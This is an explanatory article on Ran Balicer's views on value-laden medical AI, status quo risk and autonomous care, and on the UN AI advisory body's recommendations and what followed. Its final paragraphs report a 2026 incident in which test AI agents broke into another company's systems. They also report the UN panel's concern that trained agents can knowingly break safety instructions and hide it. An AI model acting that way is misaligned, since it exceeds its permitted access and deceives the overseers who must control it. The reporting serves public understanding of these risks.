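Balicer thinks people worry too much about AI's false statements and too little about its values. In the May 2026 interview with Calcalist, he gave the example of a doctor who asks a large language model whether to order a CT scan. The model may advise against the scan if the doctor mentions working for an insurance company, but recommend it if the doctor is treating the patient. In *AI Will Not Fix Health Care*, Bashe reports that Balicer said on stage at HIMSS, a large health technology conference, that "there's no such thing as AI neutrality" and called algorithms opinions embedded in code.

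His example closely resembles one in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (2024). Yu, Healey and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who was short for his age, with a growth hormone level near the cut-off for treatment. They asked it to respond as the treating doctor, the insurer and the parents in turn. Isaac Kohane of Harvard, a co-author who also shared the HIMSS stage with Balicer, later presented the case in a talk. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, GPT-4 recommended the hormone when responding as a specialist, but gave scientific grounds for refusing it when responding as an insurance representative.

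That is a single example, and GPT-4 was following the researchers' instructions about whose side to take. Balicer's scenario is more worrying because the doctor only mentions an employer and still wants the best advice for the patient. To test it, researchers would have to run many cases through several models, changing only the doctor's stated employer. No published study appears to have done this.

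Related experiments make his claim plausible. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested how models responded to simulated emergency patients who pressed for unnecessary care. The models gave in to 44% of requests for CT scans but 27% of requests for opioids, perhaps because the harm from an unnecessary scan is less immediate. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four models on one cancer case and one heart case, varying the patient's stated wishes. When no wishes were stated, GPT-5.2 rated its own advice 3.5 on a scale from 1 (conservative) to 5 (aggressive), while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2. Patients' wishes moved the ratings by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, although the models acknowledged those wishes every time. Basu's study was a small pilot, and no doctor checked the ratings.

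Balicer and Dagan are among the co-authors of a larger study of models' default values, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. The researchers wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model, and doctors reviewed them. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable options that favoured different values:

- autonomy, or respect for the patient's wishes
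- beneficence, or the patient's best interest
- nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm
- justice, or fairness between the patient and others

In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Holding the patient promotes safety but violates autonomy. A single choice is weak evidence of someone's priorities, but a person who chooses autonomy in case after case, regardless of the effect on the other values, evidently gives it priority. The researchers scored each option on each value as +1 if it promoted the value, 0 if it had no effect and −1 if it violated it. They then used logistic regression to find the four weights that best explained each participant's choices, and converted these into shares that add up to 100%.

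Twelve models answered every case ten times, and 25 American doctors answered each case once. The doctors often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. Each model, by contrast, was very consistent. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases.

Eight of the twelve models had priorities within the range of most individual doctors. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, partly funded the research.

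The result supports a more modest claim than Balicer's warning that hidden values will "control our fate". Most of the models resemble a doctor with firm opinions. But a health system that gives every patient the same model repeats one set of opinions millions of times, without the second opinion a patient could get from another doctor. For an organisation of Clalit's size, this is the study's most important finding.

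The exact profiles are less certain, because when other doctors relabelled which values each option served, only six of the 12 models kept the same highest-ranked value. The models furthest from the doctors largely remained so. The doctors were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres. The study did not test the insurer example, because every model had instructions to answer as an experienced physician.

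Simpler tools contain values too. Yu and colleagues point to the eGFR, a kidney measure that features in Balicer's usual example of C-Pi. Until 2021, American guidelines recommended adjusting the eGFR formula for Black patients, and hospitals objected that this could delay transplants. C-Pi also makes a value judgement whenever it ranks one patient above another on a doctor's list. Balicer recognises the problem, and said at HIMSS that "the toughest choice is what not to do".

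Balicer told Calcalist that OPTICA lets Clalit test whether a tool is aligned with Clalit's values. A checklist can require someone to examine this, but that person also needs a way to measure alignment. Chandak and colleagues published a method for doing so two years after OPTICA. OPTICA also covers only the products that Clalit adopts, so it can't help when doctors consult a chatbot on their own. Balicer said in late 2026 that over 40% of American doctors use AI, and that no authority supervises the product they use to choose drugs.

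### Status quo risk

Balicer also complains that public debate covers the harm AI might do but leaves out the harm that continues without it, which he calls status quo risk. In his opinion piece from around the turn of 2026, he cited the OECD working paper for the claim that roughly 15% of diagnoses in developed countries are incorrect, delayed or inaccurate. He described these as human errors that cost about 17.5% of health spending, and said AI tools can help.

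The principle is right. A regulator who delays a good tool for two years harms the patients it would have helped, even though nobody will ever identify them. Clalit's use of its COVID-19 model before anyone could test it is a good example.

However, the OECD figure does not show that AI would reduce errors. Slawomirski and colleagues write that "up to 15%" of diagnoses are wrong, depending on the setting, so 15% is the maximum, not the average. Their cost estimate also includes overdiagnosis, the detection of conditions that would never have harmed the patient. AI could make overdiagnosis worse, and they warn that searching large datasets for early disease can lead to "digital overdiagnosis".

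Their evidence on AI itself is mixed. Algorithms showed potential to make breast and tuberculosis screening more accurate. In Swiss emergency departments, a program that suggests diagnoses did not improve diagnosis. In an American study, a language model working alone diagnosed written cases better than doctors did, but doctors who could use the model did no better than doctors without it. Current models are much more capable, but even a better model will not help much if doctors ignore its correct answers or don't know how to question it.

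Many diagnostic errors also have causes that can be addressed without AI. As many as two in five adults in American hospitals go home before all their test results have arrived, and often nobody follows up on the results. When nurses or clerks took on this task, successful follow-up rose from below 10% to almost 60%. C-Pi's nightly check of blood tests addresses the same weakness, perhaps more cheaply. But status quo risk is a strong argument for a particular AI tool only if the tool does better than the best practical alternative, which may be having a clerk follow up on test results.

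Excessive caution is probably not the main problem in Europe either. Kluge (2026), in *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*, said that only 8% of countries in WHO's European region have an AI strategy for health, while nearly two-thirds already use AI in diagnosis. UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance* describes a WHO/Europe report that recommends judging progress by readiness to govern AI rather than speed of deployment. Balicer would probably accept much of this, since he argues that thoughtful regulation makes progress possible.

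### From "whisperer" to "frontline caregiver"

In the same opinion piece, Balicer described AI taking on more responsibility in three stages. It began as a "whisperer" that quietly advised doctors and has become a "navigator" that ranks cases and directs patients to particular kinds of care. In the near future, he wrote, it will begin to act as a "frontline caregiver" in simple, low-risk cases. At that stage, he wants health systems to treat it as a colleague or trainee who needs supervision and clear limits.

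At a panel discussion he chaired, Balicer said that the usual reassurance, that a doctor or nurse is always involved, would not hold for long. He said that autonomous systems would talk to patients and give them recommendations within two or three years. ynet reported the discussion on 3 December 2026 in *סימולציה של חמלה* ("A simulation of compassion"), which is sponsored content from Ribut, a forum of which Balicer is scientific director.

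David Zeltser, head of research and development at Ichilov hospital in Tel Aviv, responded to Balicer's figures on doctors' use of AI by saying that hospitals can't prevent this use and should train their staff instead. But he insisted that the treating clinician always makes the decision and that AI tools only provide advice for now. That "for now" narrows his disagreement with Balicer, because Zeltser was describing present practice and Balicer was predicting a change.

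Dina Ben Yehuda, who heads haematology at Hadassah hospital in Jerusalem, raised a different objection. She called compassion a medicine with physical effects on patients, and said that a computer could not match human silence and touch. If she is right, a system could give perfect advice and still provide worse care than a doctor. This matters more for a patient who has just learned they have cancer than for one who needs a repeat prescription, so her objection fits with Balicer's limit to simple cases. He has also argued that AI will free doctors from paperwork and give them more time to talk to patients. Whether they get that time depends on whether health systems fill it with more appointments.

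According to Ben-Gurion University's profile of Balicer, he thinks human oversight "will largely remain essential" because doctors must check that recommendations are accurate and suit the patient. The profile also mentions assistants that might do certain defined tasks directly with patients. These statements fit his forecast only if oversight comes to mean a weaker kind of checking. C-Pi's advice goes to a doctor first, but an autonomous system would advise the patient directly, and a supervisor could review only some of its conversations afterwards.

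For example, if a system holds 10,000 conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000, ten conversations a day will be dangerous. Doctors who review a random 2% of all conversations will see one of these about every five days, after about 50 have taken place. They could do better by reviewing the riskiest conversations first, but only if the system can flag them. A trainee sees far fewer patients and can ask for help, so Balicer's comparison makes supervision sound easier than it would be.

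Clalit's planned voice assistant will soon raise this problem. In November 2026 Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave Clalit $2 million over two years to build it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google.org awards Clalit $2 million to develop AI system for patient access*. Members will be able to speak to it by phone, including from a landline, in their own language or dialect. Israel National News' *Google and Clalit to build AI health assistant for 5 million patients* (2026) reports that it will use Google's Gemini models and that Clalit will run a pilot before offering it nationwide.

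Most of the assistant's planned tasks are those of a navigator, such as booking appointments and preparing patients for visits. But it will also ask about symptoms and triage patients, deciding how urgently they need care. Giving a caller with early signs of a heart attack an appointment for next week would be a dangerous medical decision, even if the assistant recommended no treatment. Clalit's announcement covered encryption and anonymity, but the published accounts do not mention who will check the triage or whether the assistant must pass OPTICA first. During the pilot, Clalit could have nurses independently assess the same callers, and publish how often the assistant judged an urgent case to be routine.

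## The UN advisory body and its report "Governing AI for Humanity"

UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the High-Level Advisory Body on AI in New York on 26 October 2023 and named its members, including Balicer, the same day. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asked for first recommendations by the end of that year on how countries should govern AI together, what its risks are, and how it could help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health, education and other matters. The group could only advise, and Guterres planned to use its proposals in negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments hoped to adopt in September 2024.

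### Members and methods

The body had 39 members from 33 countries, whom the UN selected from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists politicians and officials, such as the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, as well as professors from universities in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. Nighat Dad, who runs a digital rights group in Pakistan, was one of several members from civil society. Five members worked for technology companies (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models). James Manyika of Google co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI.

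The list gives Balicer's posts at Clalit, and he is the only member whose stated job is at a health care organisation. Members served in a personal capacity, so he did not represent Clalit.

The group published an interim report in December 2023, less than two months after it started. It proposed five principles, including that governments should base AI rules on human rights law, and seven functions for international bodies, ranging from scientific assessment to enforcement. The members then held 18 detailed sessions on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions and polled 348 AI experts in 68 countries about risks. They met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore, and released the final report on 19 September 2024.

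*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, represents a majority consensus. According to its opening note, no member has to agree with every point, so a sentence in the report is weak evidence of what any one member thinks.

### The seven recommendations

The members identified three gaps in how countries govern AI: many countries have no say, existing efforts are poorly coordinated, and promises often lead to no action. They illustrated the first gap by examining seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, had joined none.

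Governments also know much less about advanced AI than the companies that build it. To narrow this gap, the members recommended an international scientific panel of perhaps 30 to 50 independent experts, drawing lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel would mostly summarise existing research. It would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses that could serve the development goals, and extra reports when new risks appeared.

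A twice-yearly **policy dialogue** at the UN would let the excluded countries discuss AI rules with the leading ones. Companies and civil society groups would also take part. One meeting each year could focus on opportunities and the other on risks, and both could cover the panel's findings. Governments could voluntarily report serious AI incidents there.

The **AI standards exchange** was meant to address the lack of agreed definitions for words such as "fairness" and "safety". The main international standards bodies had three AI standards in 2018 and 117 by June 2024, but these did not share a common vocabulary. In medicine, for example, one developer may call a model fair if it is calibrated in every patient group, and another if its error rates are equal across groups. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, compare them and identify gaps, but would not write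 standards itself.

Poorer countries often lack the people, computers and data to use AI well. By the members' count, none of the 100 leading computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. A **capacity development network** would link training centres, ideally one or two in each region, which would share computing time, data and teachers. The centres would teach officials how to govern AI and train people to specialise in two fields, such as public health and AI.

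A **global fund for AI** would help to pay for this. The members estimated that it would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services, or less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. A modest fund could provide enough shared computing to train smaller models, such as models that teach farmers in their own language, but the members did not promise poor countries the most advanced computers.

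The **global AI data framework** would cover the data used to train AI. The members compared the market for this data to a "wild west", in which some developers take what they can and others buy exclusive access. A UN agency would begin work on common definitions, standards for recording where data came from, and template contracts for sharing it. One possible tool is a data trust, in which people or organisations pool their data and trustees decide who may use it. Several hospitals could pool records of a rare disease and set the same conditions for every developer. The framework would not create new legal rights over data.

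Finally, the members wanted a small **AI office** in the UN Secretariat. It would report to the Secretary-General, borrow some of its staff from other UN bodies and support the other six proposals. Many UN bodies already worked on AI, each within its own field. In early 2024, the UN surveyed 57 of them, received 44 replies and identified 50 documents on governing AI.

### Health, missed uses and Balicer's part

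None of the seven recommendations is specifically about health, but the subject comes up throughout the report. The members describe how researchers use AI to find early signs of Alzheimer's disease and to predict how patients will respond to treatment. They suggest pooling disease records and weather data from many countries to study how climate change affects health. They also warn that health data comes from very few places. A dozen organisations account for about half of the leading data sets, and ten of them are in North America. A model trained on such data may work badly elsewhere. Clalit's researchers tried to correct the same problem when they applied foreign heart and fracture scores to Israelis.

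In a separate survey, over 120 experts were most optimistic about AI's effects on health and education, but only 20% to 25% expected a major positive effect in these areas within three years in richer countries. The members added in a footnote that experts in each field should rigorously assess claims about AI's benefits, and Clalit's figures should be read with the same care.

The advisory body's members treat failure to use AI as a harm in its own right. They call this "missed uses" and attribute it to a lack of trust, skills and resources, and to ineffective governance. Their list of economic risks includes both underuse of AI and overuse, meaning the habit of treating technology as the answer to every problem.

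This broadly agrees with what appears to be Balicer's only public account of the discussions. In his opinion piece from around the turn of 2026, he recalled "a recurring theme" that adopting AI carelessly is dangerous, but that failing to adopt it also carries risks, which are less visible and "no less consequential". He applied the idea to diagnostic errors in developed countries when arguing about status quo risk. The report, by contrast, is mainly concerned with people who miss out because their countries lack electricity, computers or trained staff, and it lists underuse and overuse without ranking them.

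The similarity does not show that Balicer wrote those passages, since he says the theme came up repeatedly in the group. No public source appears to credit him with a particular passage or recommendation, so his influence on the text is unknown. His biography in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* mentions no role in the drafting. Cliffipedia's *Ran Balicer*, a copy of an older online encyclopedia article, gives him "a significant role" in drafting the UN's AI policy documents. It is a weak source, and it dates his appointment to September 2023, a month before Guterres announced the members.

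### Why the members did not propose an AI agency

Guterres had asked the body to consider a new international AI agency, which could monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and check whether countries were keeping their promises. The members decided not to recommend one at that stage.

The advisory body found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and it wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year. People who commented on the interim report also pointed out that an agency would have no rules to enforce until countries agreed on a treaty.

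The members also doubted that existing agencies were good models. The usual comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear weapons require particular materials, cost a great deal and are hard to hide, whereas private companies control most AI, and a harmful use of it may be cheap and easy to conceal.

The advisory body named developments that could justify an agency later: the prospect of AI systems that people can't control or contain, systems that nobody can trace back to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". But it acknowledged that AI moves so fast that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear, so it proposed that the scientific panel watch for danger. This helps only if governments act on the panel's warnings, and nothing in the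 report would require them to.

### Criticisms and replies

The most serious objection to the report is therefore that it proposes weak powers. During the consultations, some participants asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth" rather than one that only coordinates. None of the seven recommendations would force a company to report an accident or withdraw a dangerous product. The members replied that the case for an agency with enforcement powers "has not been made thus far". Their political judgement was probably right, and a proposal that governments ignored would have achieved nothing. But the world may still need such an agency, even if governments are reluctant to create it.

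The members from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI may have had conflicts of interest, because strict international rules would impose new duties on their companies. A Google executive helped to lead the body, which declined to propose an enforcement agency. One reply is that members served in a personal capacity and that company staff know things about AI that outsiders don't. The report also criticises "open-washing", in which companies exaggerate how open their models are, and warns that a few firms hold too much power. After publication, Nazneen Rajani, who had joined the body from Hugging Face, wrote an article for Fortune under a headline about big technology companies and rich nations hijacking AI development.

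These replies are only partly convincing. People who serve in a personal capacity still have an interest in their employer's success, and companies have less to lose from strong criticism than from strong enforcement. A milder form of the same caution applies to Balicer, whose organisation had invested in AI for over a decade and had reason to favour its adoption.

The proposals also overlap with existing work. The members themselves counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles on AI, and then proposed several new institutions. The scientific panel in particular resembles an international report on the safety of advanced AI that the British government had already commissioned, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, came to lead both. The members answered that the panel should build on such work, and that only the UN includes every country. Universal membership is a good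 reason for the dialogue, because the 118 excluded countries had no other forum. It is a weaker reason for the scientific panel, since a finding about AI is equally true whichever body publishes it, but governments outside the rich world may be more willing to trust a UN panel.

### What became of the recommendations

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out. The final report can't have shaped much of the wording so late, but negotiators already knew many of its ideas from the interim report and a year of consultations. Draft UN slides, also called *Governing AI for Humanity*, describe how the Compact dealt with the proposals.

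| Recommendation | Response in the Compact |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Governments committed to establish it |
| Policy dialogue | Governments committed to start it, alongside existing UN meetings |
| Standards exchange | They called on standards bodies to work together |
| Capacity network and global fund | They asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI training and resources, taking the fund proposal into account |
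| Data framework | They called for cooperation on representative, high-quality data sets |
| AI office | They asked the Secretary-General to propose an office for digital cooperation |

In the Compact, governments made firm commitments only to the panel and the dialogue. The office followed in early 2025, when the staff of the Secretary-General's technology envoy became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose remit is wider than AI. The Compact's wording left governments free to do very little about the other proposals. At the same summit, Google's chief executive announced the company's own $120 million programme for AI education and training around the world. The amount was about a third of the lowest yearly sum that the members thought a global fund would need.

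The panel is the clearest result of the advisory body's work. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* traces it to the body's recommendation. The UN General Assembly established the panel by resolution on 26 August 2025. Guterres then proposed 40 experts, and the Assembly approved them, according to JNS's *Important for Israeli to be on United Nations panel on artificial intelligence*. Balicer is not on the panel. Its only Israeli member is Lior Rokach, a computer scientist at Ben-Gurion University, where Balicer also teaches, according to The Media Line's *Israeli AI Researcher Selected for New UN Panel*. The UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates.

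The panel first met on 3 March 2026. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel will succeed only if it understands governments' political situations, so that they listen to it, and stays free of their control, so that people believe it. Meeting both conditions is difficult because the governments that approve the experts' appointments may later dislike their findings.

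On 1 July 2026 the panel, led jointly by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covered seven areas, from the economy to human rights, and appeared the week before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva. The advisory body had intended scientists to report first and governments then to discuss the evidence. The panel also repeated the advisory body's worry about timing, warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

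The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, complexity increases roughly three- to eightfold in a year, so a yearly report would soon be out of date.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first extra report on 21 September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that present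 training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

When the advisory body polled experts in May 2024, fewer than half were concerned or very concerned that AI acting on its own would soon cause much more serious harm. Only one other risk on the list concerned fewer than half of them. The advisory body gave the prospect of uncontrollable systems as one reason to reconsider an international agency, and governments now have much better grounds for doing so than in 2024. However, the 2026 incident did not prove that AI had become uncontrollable, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control.
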